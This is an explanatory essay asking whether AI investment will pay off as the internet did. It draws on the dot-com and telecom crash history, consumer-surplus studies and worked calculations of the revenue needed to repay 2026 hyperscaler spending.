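# Whether the Returns to AI Investment Will Match Those of the Internet Era

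## What is being compared when AI returns are set against the internet's?

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, technology companies have spent heavily on artificial intelligence (AI), and they plan to spend trillions of dollars in the coming years. Defenders of the spending often point to the internet, which also attracted huge investments before anyone knew how investors would recover them. After the crash of 2000, it went on to support some of the most profitable companies in the world. Sceptics think the comparison is misleading because the internet paid off through consumer services that were cheap to build and spread, whereas those markets are now full and the valuable problems that remain are hard to turn into products.

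For this comparison, the internet era runs from roughly 1995, when the web was opening to ordinary commerce, into the 2010s, by which time search, online shopping and social media were established businesses. The AI boom covers a much shorter period, from late 2022 to the present, December 2026. Someone who judged the internet after four years, in 1999, would have done so near the top of the stock market and reached nearly the opposite verdict from someone who judged it in 2002.

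Most of the current excitement is about the large language model (LLM), a general AI model trained mainly on text and code. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that developers adjust the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it represents a vast body of text well enough to choose the next word. Further training adapts it to follow instructions. A company can then sell it as a chatbot or run it as an agent, which uses tools such as a code editor and works through a task in many steps. A specialised model handles one kind of data or task, such as predicting protein structures or controlling the plasma in a fusion experiment. People often credit "AI" in general with the achievements of specialised models, but the sceptical argument is mostly about general models.

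Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI are mostly data centres, chips and power supply. Much of this AI spending comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. The cost of capital is the yearly return that investors require to fund a project. If it is 10 per cent, a project that takes $100 and pays back $105 a year later makes a profit, but its investors could have had $110 by investing elsewhere at the same risk.

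### The sceptical argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The internet's returns came from services that were easy to productise, that is, to turn into something a company can sell repeatedly at a profit.
2. The markets for such services are now saturated.
3. The large prizes left are hard scientific and engineering problems, such as drug discovery, fusion power and autonomous driving.
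4. General AI, which now mostly means language models, does not make those problems easy.
5. So the returns to AI investment will fall short of the internet's.

Jim Covello, head of global equity research at Goldman Sachs, argued much of this in June 2024. In remarks reported in Data Center Dynamics' *$1tn to be spent on AI data centers, chips and utility upgrades*, he said that the internet was a low-cost technology even in its infancy and that online retailers used it to replace expensive incumbents. He saw AI as the reverse. A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is the AI industry in a bubble?*, quotes his example that AI could update the historical data in his team's company models faster than people could, but at six times the cost.

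Because of that expense, Covello argued, AI must solve "extremely complex and important problems" for businesses if it is to earn an adequate return (quoted in Willison, 2024). *Some pundits sound alarm on AI's $1 trillion gamble* (Buntz, 2024) also quotes his view that AI "isn't designed to do" this.

Covello's reasoning differs slightly from the five steps. In the steps, hard problems matter because companies have used up the easy ones, whereas Covello thinks they matter because AI costs so much that solving easy ones would never repay it. Evidence against one argument may therefore not affect the other. If AI became very cheap, Covello's argument would weaken, but unserved markets would still be scarce.

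How cheap AI can become depends largely on marginal cost, the cost of serving one more user or answering one more request, which for a web page is close to nothing. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI similarly, as capital with high fixed costs and relatively low replication costs. But Toby Ord, a philosopher quoted in the forum post, notes that developers now improve answers partly by having the model compute for longer on each request. Unlike the one-off cost of training, that expense recurs with every use.

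The claim about saturated markets has support from an AI optimist, Covello's colleague George Lee. In Goldman Sachs' podcast *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), Lee said that the existing profits AI companies might take over, added up industry by industry, still fall short of what the planned spending requires. He concludes that AI has to create new economic activity, as he thinks earlier technological waves did. Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026) reports a related estimate from Goldman's bankers, who put software at less than 0.5 per cent of world output and expect the next wave of deals in factories, mines, utilities and oil rigs. They regard this as an opportunity, but a sceptic would see industries that are slow and expensive to change.

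Even if consumer internet services are full, that alone doesn't show that only very hard problems remain. Jerry Neumann, a retired venture investor writing in Colossus in 2025, names professional services, healthcare, education, finance and creative work as fields where AI could raise productivity. He estimates that they make up between a third and a half of the world economy and have gained little from earlier automation. A company that sold all of them help with ordinary paperwork would not need a scientific breakthrough.

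Basis Point Insight's *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* gives a historical reason to doubt that language models ease the hard problems. Scientists have long had internet-connected PCs, with instant access to the world's accumulated knowledge, but these did not bring the leap in discovery that the microscope and the telescope did. The strength of the analogy depends on how closely a language model resembles a better library. An agent that carries out part of the research is a different sort of tool, and experience with search engines may be a poor guide to it.

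Covello revised some of his views in the June 2026 podcast. He said that consumers had taken up AI far faster than he expected, that the technology had made "incredible progress", and that he had been wrong to predict that hyperscalers would cut capital expenditure if their shares lagged. But he said he was at least as sceptical about the economics as before. These views are consistent, because AI can do remarkable things and investors can still lose money if the benefit goes to somebody else.

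### Four meanings of "returns"

People use the word "returns" for at least four quantities, and a technology can score well on one and badly on another.

Stock market gains, which shareholders make from rising prices and dividends, depend on expectations as much as on results. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write the price of an asset as *P* = *F* + *B*, where *F* is the value today of the cash the asset will pay and *B* is any part of the price that rests only on the hope of selling for more. An investor can profit from a rise in *B* by selling before it falls.

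The private return compares company profits with the money that companies and their investors put in. Productivity growth measures how much more the whole economy produces per hour worked, or per combined unit of labour and capital (total factor productivity). Consumer surplus is the gap between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. A free phone map may be worth hundreds of dollars a year to a driver, but none of that value appears in anyone's accounts. The social return measures the whole gain to society, including consumer surplus.

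A hypothetical example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose the people of a town make a million river crossings a year by ferry, at $5 each, which just covers the ferry's costs. Two companies each raise $15 million from shareholders to build a bridge that will last twenty years and cost 10 cents per crossing to run. Each tells its investors that it will win all the traffic at a toll of $3. That would leave $2.9 million a year after running costs, and at a 10 per cent cost of capital, twenty years of such income is worth about $25 million today. Each company's market value therefore rises well above the $15 million it raised.

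Then both bridges open. The construction money is already spent, so each company prefers a low toll to an empty bridge, and they undercut each other until the toll reaches 10 cents. Neither recovers any of its building costs. Passengers save $4.90 on every crossing. Over twenty years, valued at the same 10 per cent, that saving is worth about $42 million, against the $30 million that the two bridges cost. Productivity has risen too. Even with the cost of both bridges spread over their lifetimes, a crossing uses about $3.60 of labour and capital where it used to take $5. The town is richer, but the investors have lost everything, except for those who sold at a large profit the week before the opening.

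Neumann argues that something like this happened with container shipping. The first container ship sailed in 1956, and containers later transformed world trade. But every large shipping line saw the benefits and entered the business, and the price war that followed passed most of the gain to the companies whose goods they carried. He can find only one founder and one outside investor who grew rich from containerisation itself. He thinks newcomers did better with the personal computer because established firms ignored it long enough for them to build a defensible position. He expects AI to follow the shipping pattern, since nobody is ignoring it.

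Economists call an innovator's ability to keep part of the gain appropriability, and it varies by industry. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), which summarises work by the economist William Nordhaus, contrasts weather forecasting, where knowledge is public and improvements reach users as lower prices, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents may let a producer keep a large share. Sceptics seldom discuss how this complicates their argument. A service that is easy to build is often easy to copy, whereas solving a hard problem may bring a patent or a lead of several years. Difficulty can therefore lower the chance of a return but raise its size.

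The phrase "fall short" needs a benchmark. AI investment might earn less than the internet did and still beat its cost of capital, which would satisfy most investors. It might also beat the cost of capital on the money companies spend and still cause heavy losses for people who bought shares at prices that assumed far higher returns. Results will also differ between layers of the industry, since a chipmaker can profit from orders that its customers never earn back. Wang and Chen recommend judging chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and application firms separately.

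### General-purpose technologies

The comparison with the internet is based on a larger claim, that AI is a general-purpose technology. Baily and colleagues identify such technologies by three features: wide adoption, further inventions in the fields that use them, and continued improvement in the core technology, which starts the cycle again. Steam engines and electricity are standard examples, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the internet among them.

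*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, uses three older inventions to explain why the category matters. The light bulb raised productivity growth while people were installing it. Once everyone had one, growth returned to its former rate, but output stayed permanently higher. The dynamo, which generates electricity, made possible a long succession of other inventions. The microscope improved research itself, so the paper classes it among "inventions in the method of invention." If AI is like the dynamo or the microscope, new uses would follow after its current markets are full, so saturation today would reveal little about future markets.

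The 2026 paper by Baily and colleagues finds suggestive evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for invention, like the microscope. *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reaches a similar view on the three marks of a general-purpose technology. Neither finding shows what investors will earn. General-purpose technologies can also take longer to raise productivity than most shareholders would wait. Baily and colleagues note that the main advances behind electronic computing were in place by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came some fifty years later.

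### What would test each premise

The claim that easy products made the internet profitable can be tested against the record of who earned what from 1995 onwards, which is also the benchmark for AI returns. Judging whether the easy markets are full requires knowing where AI companies' revenue comes from now, and whether it is new spending or money taken from older software and advertising.

The claim that the remaining prizes are hard to productise needs an explanation of what makes them hard, and examples. Autonomous driving is the most advanced example, since companies already sell rides. Drug discovery and fusion are examples too, and they are also relevant to the claim that general AI does not help. That claim is about language models, so a specialised model's success does not refute it. The direct test of that claim is what language models have achieved on hard scientific problems. Some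 of these are verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly and cheaply, as with a computer-checked proof. In others, the bottleneck is a clinical trial or a reactor that takes years to build.

The conclusion depends on two separate calculations. The first compares capital expenditure with the revenue needed to repay it, and covers only private returns. The second estimates how large the gains to society could be and how they would be divided among AI companies, the businesses that use AI and the public. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI companies might go into drug discovery or autonomous cars themselves and keep profits that would otherwise go to their customers.

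## What did the internet era return, and to whom?

Internet users got the largest and most dependable gains. Shareholders did well or badly depending on when they bought, and the companies that laid the cables lost much of their investors' money.

### Share prices

The usual measure of the boom is the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy with technology companies. It stood at 1,052 at the end of 1995 and at 4,069 four years later, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Historical stock prices and yields, 1949–2003* (2021). Reuters' *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015) reports that the index peaked at 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000, fell to 1,114.11 in 2002 and did not set another record until 23 April 2015, when it closed at 5,056.06.

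After falling 78 per cent, an index must rise to about four and a half times its low to regain its earlier level. Consumer prices also rose during those fifteen years. Fox Business' *By the numbers* (2015) puts the 2000 peak at 6,908 after adjusting for inflation, so the index's 2015 record was still about 27 per cent below that peak in real terms.

Technology shares accounted for most of the losses. AP (2013) reported that while the Nasdaq fell from peak to trough, the broader S&P 500 lost 44 per cent and the Dow Jones average of thirty large companies lost 27 per cent.

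Three hypothetical investors who bought and held the Nasdaq index illustrate how much the purchase date mattered. The first bought at the end of 1996, when the index stood at 1,291, the second at the peak in March 2000, and the third at the low on 9 October 2002. The index closed at 24,186.78 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

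The yearly return is (end price ÷ start price)^(1 ÷ years) − 1. For the second buyer, the index grew 4.79-fold over 26.7 years, and 4.79^(1 ÷ 26.7) is about 1.060, or 6.0 per cent a year. The table gives each buyer's yearly return at three dates, calculated the same way, without counting dividends or adjusting for inflation.

| Bought | Yearly return to October 2002 | To April 2015 | To December 2026 |
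|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1996 | −2.5% | 7.7% | 10.3% |
| 10 March 2000 | −44% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| 9 October 2002 | – | 12.8% | 13.6% |

All three buyers owned the same technology. If investors wanted 10 per cent a year for holding such risky shares, the first buyer only just got it after thirty years, and the second is still well behind. The last column overstates the internet's returns, because part of the rise since 2015 reflects hopes for AI. The second buyer's whole gain came after the first fifteen years.

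### The companies that built the network

Telecom companies built the internet's physical network, and their investors fared worst. Digging a trench for fibre-optic cable is expensive, but carrying one more customer's traffic afterwards costs very little. *Beyond the Turmoil*, an article by Gerena for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes how this encouraged every carrier to get big fast. They all expected huge demand and made large investments without coordinating. In Washington, D.C., companies dug up the streets so often that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenches.

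Executives justified the building by claiming that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied the traffic data, found one source of the claim. In a mailing-list post, he quotes an April 1998 US Commerce Department paper that attributed the figure to UUNET, a network company owned by the carrier WorldCom. He says UUNET's claims in those years seem to have been about its network's capacity rather than its traffic.

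Traffic was really doubling about once a year, as Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, shows. The difference is enormous, because doubling every three months for four years multiplies traffic about 65,000 times, whereas doubling every year multiplies it 16 times. Carriers also applied the internet's growth rate to their whole business. At the end of 1997 the internet accounted for only 10 per cent of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Private business lines accounted for 45 per cent and were growing by 40 per cent a year, while telephone calls accounted for the other 45 per cent and were growing by 10 per cent. Over four years, those rates give

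0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

so total demand should have roughly quadrupled by the end of 2001, which is also Odlyzko's estimate of what happened.

Capacity grew about 500-fold in the same period. Carriers increased the miles of fibre fivefold, and new equipment that sends many colours of light down one strand raised each strand's capacity about a hundredfold. Even without new fibre, capacity could have grown 25 times as much as demand.

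Estimates of how much of the fibre carried traffic vary, partly because people measured different things. Deseret News reported in 2001 that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of fibre, of which only 5 per cent was active. Merrill Lynch estimated that less than 9 per cent was in use worldwide, according to Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). The venture capital firm Redpoint puts use at the peak of the bubble below 3 per cent, according to City AM's *Why the AI boom can't be compared to the dotcom bubble*.

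With so much spare capacity, prices collapsed. A fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 and $194,000 in 2002, according to figures that Gerena cites. But the carriers still had their debts, which InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies* put at $650 billion. Global Crossing, 360networks and Williams Communications went bankrupt, and on 21 July 2002 WorldCom followed with what AP called the biggest corporate bankruptcy in history.

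Fraud made matters worse. At a hearing that month, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace* (2006), Senator Ernest Hollings said WorldCom had faked $3.8 billion of profits. He estimated that the industry had lost $2 trillion in stock value and more than 480,000 jobs in eighteen months.

Most telecom shareholders never got their money back. Kai Wu, who runs the investment firm Sparkline Capital, calculates that telecom shares fell 92 per cent and were still 60 per cent below their peak twenty-five years later. Morningstar's *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors* reports his research and notes that his firm sells funds based on it.

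Outside telecoms, the losses fell mostly on shareholders and venture capitalists rather than on banks. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, argues in Arab News (2025) that this is why the crash caused no systemic financial failure.

### Why the fibre mattered after its owners had gone

When carriers went bankrupt, their cable stayed in the ground. Creditors sold the networks for a fraction of what they cost to build, according to TechFinitive's *The infrastructure nobody wanted is the infrastructure everyone uses*. A telecom researcher told Gerena that some sold for one cent on the dollar. Buyers who paid so little could charge low prices and still make money. Level 3, a carrier that had itself come close to breaching the terms of its bank loans, grew by absorbing failed competitors' capacity, and CenturyLink bought it for $34 billion in 2017.

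Low prices then helped companies that had barely started, or did not yet exist, when the networks were being built. Wu estimates that spare capacity cut the cost of bandwidth by 90 per cent after the crash, which helped Netflix and Facebook to grow. Neither had to pay what the network had cost to build, so the telecom investors in effect subsidised them without planning to.

Fibre was well suited to this reuse because its capacity depends largely on the equipment at each end. Owners can replace that equipment and send far more data through the same fibre, so cables laid once served several generations of technology. Frey contrasts this with AI chips, which age within years.

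The popular version of this story may give the old cables too much credit. One contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, had the impression from people in the field that companies never lit much of the fibre from around 2000, because better fibre came on the market. That is hearsay, but it would fit with the fall in prices, because an idle strand that its owner could switch on at any time limits what other carriers can charge.

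### Why consumer services were easy to productise

The fibre carriers and the consumer internet companies appeared to have similar costs, with a large outlay at the start and very little for each extra customer. The carriers went bankrupt, while several advantages combined to make a few of the consumer companies some of the most profitable businesses in the world.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) note in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* that digital goods have a marginal cost near zero, so supplying a copy to each user costs almost nothing. Suppose a service costs $50 million a year to develop and run, and brings in $5 a year per user. If serving each user costs 10 cents a year, the company breaks even at about 10 million users and makes a profit of $440 million a year at 100 million. If serving each user costs $4, it breaks even at 50 million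 users and makes only $50 million a year at 100 million. A company with the lower cost per user can afford to lose money for years while it grows.

**Advertising.** People hesitate to pay even a few dollars for something unfamiliar, but advertising let companies earn revenue from each user without charging them. A search query also shows what a person wants at that moment, which makes the advertising space beside the results unusually valuable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that some popular services, such as WhatsApp and Wikipedia, had no advertising revenue.

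**Network effects** make a messaging service more useful as more people join. A hundred members can form 4,950 different pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500, so ten times the members means about a hundred times the possible conversations. A newcomer with better software still has to persuade people to leave a service their friends use. A cable between Los Angeles and New York is no more useful to a customer whose friends also use it, so any carrier's line will do. Customers pick the cheapest, and competition pushes the price down towards marginal cost, as it did with the two rival bridges.

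Errors in internet products harmed few customers. A poor search result, for example, takes the user a few seconds and another click to get past. Companies could therefore release an unfinished product, watch what people did with it and correct it the next day, with customers doing much of the testing.

Internet companies faced light regulation. They could open a website without first proving to a regulator that it was safe and effective. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 also protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, so a social network could add millions of members without checking every message first.

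The sceptics' first premise is therefore roughly right but incomplete. Low costs and lenient rules explain how the services spread so quickly, but not why rivals failed to compete the profits away when they had done so in fibre. To keep its profits, a company needed network effects or some other advantage of size.

### The survivors, and what hindsight hides

According to Wu's research, seven of the winners, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google, Nvidia and Tesla, earned an annual profit of 22.5 per cent on the capital invested in them, more than twice a 10 per cent cost of capital. They also needed little equipment, with capital expenditure at only 4 per cent of their revenue in 2012. The return is not purely an internet figure, because Nvidia makes chips and Tesla makes cars. It also covers companies chosen because they succeeded, and the average for every internet company that raised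 money would be much lower.

An investor in March 2000 could not have bought shares in most of the companies that people now cite as proof that the internet paid off. Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, the year Facebook launched. Amazon was already public, but it is a poor example of a business that was cheap to build, because it had to run warehouses and deliver parcels. Covello is right that online retailers could replace more expensive incumbents, but Amazon, which opened in 1995, did not report a full-year profit until 2003.

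The failures looked much like the successes at the time. Smith (2025), in *Everyone's wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*, recalls TheGlobe.com, whose shares rose 606 per cent on their first day although it had only venture funding and no revenue. As an online community, it could have benefited from the network effects that later made Facebook rich. Pets.com spent $300 million in 268 days before going bankrupt. Shipping heavy bags of pet food costs money on every order, and selling online does not remove that cost. Commerce One reached a value of $21 billion with minimal revenue.

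Investors could be right about a company's growth and still lose money. Wu followed a group of "dot-com darlings" from 2000 to 2019 and found that their sales grew by 12 per cent a year, as promised. But their shares lost 80 per cent by 2002, and investors took eighteen years to break even, because the starting price was so high. In 2000 the shares cost 33 times yearly sales, and that ratio later fell to 5. Sales had to grow 6.6-fold to make up for that fall, which takes almost seventeen years at 12 per cent a year.

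### Productivity

The economy gained sooner than most shareholders did. Fernald and Wang (2015), in *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth*, report that output per hour in US business grew by about 1.5 per cent a year from the early 1970s to 1995. The rate more than doubled from 1995 to 2003, then returned to roughly its old pace. Frey gives a similar average of about 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004.

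Eight years of productivity growth at 3 per cent a year instead of 1.5 per cent left output per hour about 12 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The economy kept that gain after the surge ended, as it kept the gains from the light bulb.

The internet's share of the gain is harder to determine. Fernald and Wang find that industries producing information technology accounted for over half of the growth in total factor productivity in the late 1990s, though they made up only 5 per cent of the economy. Much of that growth came from better hardware, as competition between chipmakers brought new chips to market faster. In the early 2000s, industries that used the technology heavily, such as wholesale trade and telecommunications, contributed more than those that produced it.

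Fernald and Wang think these businesses first had to reorganise, which took time and money and raised measured productivity only later. Retailers, for instance, had done most of this by the early 2000s, and the improvements that followed were smaller.

The productivity surge came mainly from chips, computers and changes inside businesses rather than from consumer internet services. Search advertising and online video were still small at the time, and Facebook launched after the fast growth had ended. Most of the value of later consumer services does not appear in the productivity figures.

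### What the services were worth to users

Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the information sector made up about 4 to 5 per cent of US output in 2016, the same share as thirty-five years earlier, although people by then spent much of their lives online. They tried to measure the value that such figures leave out by finding out how much people would want to be paid to give up a service.

For Facebook, the researchers recruited a representative sample of US users in 2016 and another in 2017. They offered each person a single sum, between $1 and $1,000, to give up Facebook for a month. Varying the sum between people showed how the share who chose to keep Facebook changed with the offer. The researchers also told participants that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200, and would pay only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. This gave people a reason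 to answer honestly.

The median user wanted $48.49 to give up Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely ($32 to $72 and $27 to $52), so it is unclear whether Facebook's value to users fell. Heavier users and people with more friends on the site wanted more money, as one would expect if the answers reflected real value.

In a laboratory test with students in Europe, the median price students asked to give up WhatsApp for a month was €536, against €97 for Facebook and €59 for digital maps. They said they used WhatsApp to keep in touch with family, friends and classmates. The median for Twitter was zero. Networks that look similar can therefore differ greatly in their value to members.

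A larger survey, with 64,940 answers over the two years, covered whole categories of service, but the choices were hypothetical. The 2017 medians were as follows.

| Service given up for a year | Median payment wanted | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All search engines | $17,530 | $13,947–$22,080 |
| All email | $8,414 | $6,886–$10,218 |
| All digital maps | $3,648 | $2,687–$5,051 |
| All online video | $1,173 | $940–$1,490 |
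| All online shopping | $842 | $700–$1,020 |
| All social media | $322 | $240–$432 |
| All music services | $168 | $129–$217 |
| All messaging | $155 | $114–$210 |

Many readers will doubt the values at the top of this table. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), found it hard to believe that search engines were worth more than $17,000 a year to a typical person. The researchers suggest that many people need search and email for their jobs, so their answers partly reflected the risk of losing income. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Adding the eight medians would be misleading, since they total about $32,000, a full year's pay for many workers.

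The order of the categories is more reliable than the amounts. A different method, which asked people to pick the best and worst options from lists that included losing services and losing salary, produced results that correlated closely with the survey's (0.911). Video subscribers paid about $120 to $240 a year, and the median person's gain beyond that price was five to ten times as large.

NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* (2023) uses a survey of 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries to estimate the total gain to users. Ten services, including Google Search, YouTube and Amazon's shop, were worth $2.52 trillion to Facebook users in those countries, nearly 6 per cent of the countries' output. Users in the United States accounted for $1.29 trillion of that. Facebook alone was worth $284 billion to its users in the 13 countries, while Meta's worldwide advertising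 revenue from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp together was $115 billion. Shareholders received less than that, because profit is smaller than revenue. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which has an interest in a high figure for users, though the $115 billion did not depend on their survey.

These figures measure what a person would lose by leaving a service while everyone else stayed, including contact with friends. They don't show whether society would be worse off if a social network closed for everyone at once. This problem is smaller for search and maps, which are useful even if a person's friends don't use them.

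The same team of economists now uses similar questions to track generative AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth* estimates its value to American users, beyond what they pay, at $116 billion a year in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. The 2026 figure, from less than four years after ChatGPT appeared, is about a seventh of the American figure for the ten older services.

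## How much is being spent on AI, and how much revenue would repay it?

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, plan $720 billion to $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, most of it for AI. To repay that year's spending, they and their customers would need roughly $250 billion to $480 billion of revenue a year, depending on how long the chips stay useful.

### What the companies are spending

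The companies' own plans are the best check on analysts' totals. Amazon still expects to spend $220 billion this year, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts to expect about $170 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Meta plans to spend $135 billion to $145 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains and $2.12 Billion in Negative Free Cash*). Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months, and Rijo (2026) calculates that it needs to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan (*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

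| Company | 2025 | 2026 plan | What the 2026 figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn | about $220bn | Robots and satellites as well as data centres |
| Alphabet | $91bn | $195–205bn | All property and equipment |
| Microsoft | about $118bn | about $170bn | Finance leases (long rentals that count as purchases) |
| Meta | about $72bn | $135–145bn | Principal payments on finance leases |
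| Total | about $410bn | $720–740bn | |

The 2025 figures for Microsoft and Meta are sums of what they reported each quarter.

Chang's *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (2026) puts the same four companies' 2026 total at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier. A Chinese news report, 中财网's *AI资本开支狂飙 算力需求撑起高ROIIC* (2026), gives $870.5 billion for American hyperscalers but doesn't list the companies. The difference is about what Oracle and the specialist AI cloud firms might add, so the higher figure probably includes them.

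Morgan Stanley expects $917 billion of data-centre spending from the same four companies in 2026, according to another Chinese report, 李's *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* That is nearly $190 billion more than the companies plan to spend in total. The bank may be counting data centres that developers build and hyperscalers rent, or equipment that arrives before anyone pays for it. Its 2025 figure, $466 billion, is also higher than the companies' own.

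Forecasts have risen quickly. In January, Ren and Reinicke (2026) reported in *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* that these companies were expected to spend about $440 billion over the following year. By October, the companies' plans were two-thirds higher. Morgan Stanley expects spending to rise a further 60 per cent in 2027, to $1.47 trillion, but only 12 per cent in 2028, because chips, land, power and labour are scarce. 中财网 gives $1.36 trillion for 2027. If the companies' own plans grew by 60 per cent, they would reach about $1.2 trillion.

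Wang and Chen report that Goldman Sachs's supply-side model forecasts AI-related capital expenditure of about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. Morgan Stanley expects four companies alone to pass $1.6 trillion in 2028.

These sums are larger than the telecom boom's even as a share of GDP. US telecom companies invested roughly $120 billion in 2000, their peak year, which was a little over 1 per cent of a GDP of about $10 trillion. The four hyperscalers' plans for 2026 come to about 2.3 per cent of a US GDP of about $32 trillion, and 中财网's figure for 2027 would be 4.1 per cent. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the hyperscalers build in many countries and Amazon's total covers more than computing.

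### The revenue that one year's spending requires

A lender who provides $100 at 10 per cent for five years can ask for equal yearly payments of $26.38. In the first year, $10 of that is interest and $16.38 repays the loan. The interest shrinks each year as the debt does, and the last payment clears it. An investor in a data centre needs the same thing from its customers: the money back before the equipment becomes worthless, plus a return on whatever is still outstanding. The yearly charge is

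K·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

where K is the spending, r the cost of capital and L the life of the asset in years. With the midpoint of the 2026 plans, $730 billion, a 10 per cent cost of capital and a five-year life, it is

730 × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^−5) = 73 / 0.379 ≈ $193 billion a year.

Companies measure data centres by the power they draw, and Morgan Stanley's estimates imply a price of about $39 billion per gigawatt, so $730 billion buys about 19 gigawatts. Drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, which cost $0.7 billion at 8 cents each. Electricity for all 19 gigawatts therefore costs about $13 billion a year. Repairs, staff, insurance and network links might cost another 4 per cent of the purchase price each year, or $29 billion. These running costs total $42 billion a year and raise the revenue the computers need to bring in to $235 billion a year.

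Companies also need researchers, programmers and sales staff to turn computing into products customers want, and they give a lot of computing away. If these costs take 30 cents of each dollar of revenue, the revenue needed is $235 billion / 0.7, or about $335 billion. The 4 per cent and the 30 cents are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out tax.

| Life of the assets | Yearly charge on $730bn | With running costs | With staff, research and sales |
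|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $294bn | $336bn | about $480bn |
| 5 years | $193bn | $235bn | about $335bn |
| 8 years | $137bn | $179bn | about $255bn |

The cost of capital affects the charge less than the assets' useful life does. At 8 per cent, the rate 中财网 cites for hyperscalers, the charge assuming a five-year life falls only from $193 billion to $183 billion.

The table applies a chip's lifespan to all the spending, which overstates the annual charge. About 75 per cent of Microsoft's spending now goes on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50 per cent a year ago, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. If the other quarter pays for buildings and power equipment that last twenty years, the annual charge falls to $166 billion with five-year chips, and from $294 billion to $242 billion with three-year chips. The shift towards chips also means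 that a growing share of the spending has to pay for itself quickly.

Nobody knows what useful life to assume for a chip. Most chips keep working for years, but newer ones do more with the same electricity, so the rent that an old chip can earn falls. Its useful life ends when the rent no longer covers its running costs. At present, 中财网 reports rising rents for AI chips, and Hood said that Microsoft still has more demand than it can supply. A shortage keeps old chips profitable, while a glut would make them unprofitable sooner. A fall in demand would therefore both cut revenue and shorten the life in the formula.

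Companies have not yet deducted most of this cost from their reported profits. They spread the price of equipment over its expected life, as depreciation, starting when it enters service. Alphabet bought $184 billion of property and equipment in the five quarters to September 2026. Spread evenly over five years, that would be $9.2 billion of depreciation a quarter. According to Rijo's figures, Alphabet's depreciation last quarter was $8.4 billion on everything it owns, including older purchases. Some of the difference is due to buildings, which last much longer than five years, but some is due to equipment that has not begun to depreciate.

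### What AI earns now

No company's accounts give a clean total for AI revenue, but figures for the largest parts are available. OpenAI told investors that its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. By the end of September, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17.0 billion in the quarter, or $68 billion at a yearly rate, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. At these rates, the two developers' combined revenue is about $118 billion a year.

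The cloud divisions sell computing to AI developers and other businesses. In the same quarter Amazon (2026) reported sales of $46.0 billion at Amazon Web Services (AWS), up 39 per cent, and 财联社 gives $33.2 billion for Microsoft's Azure, up 48 per cent. Google Cloud's sales rose 103 per cent to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Together these sales come to $440 billion at a yearly rate, but that includes ordinary storage, databases and websites. Their growth over the past year, about $157 billion at a yearly rate, is a rough measure of the AI part. It includes some growth unrelated to AI and leaves out the AI revenue that already existed a year ago.

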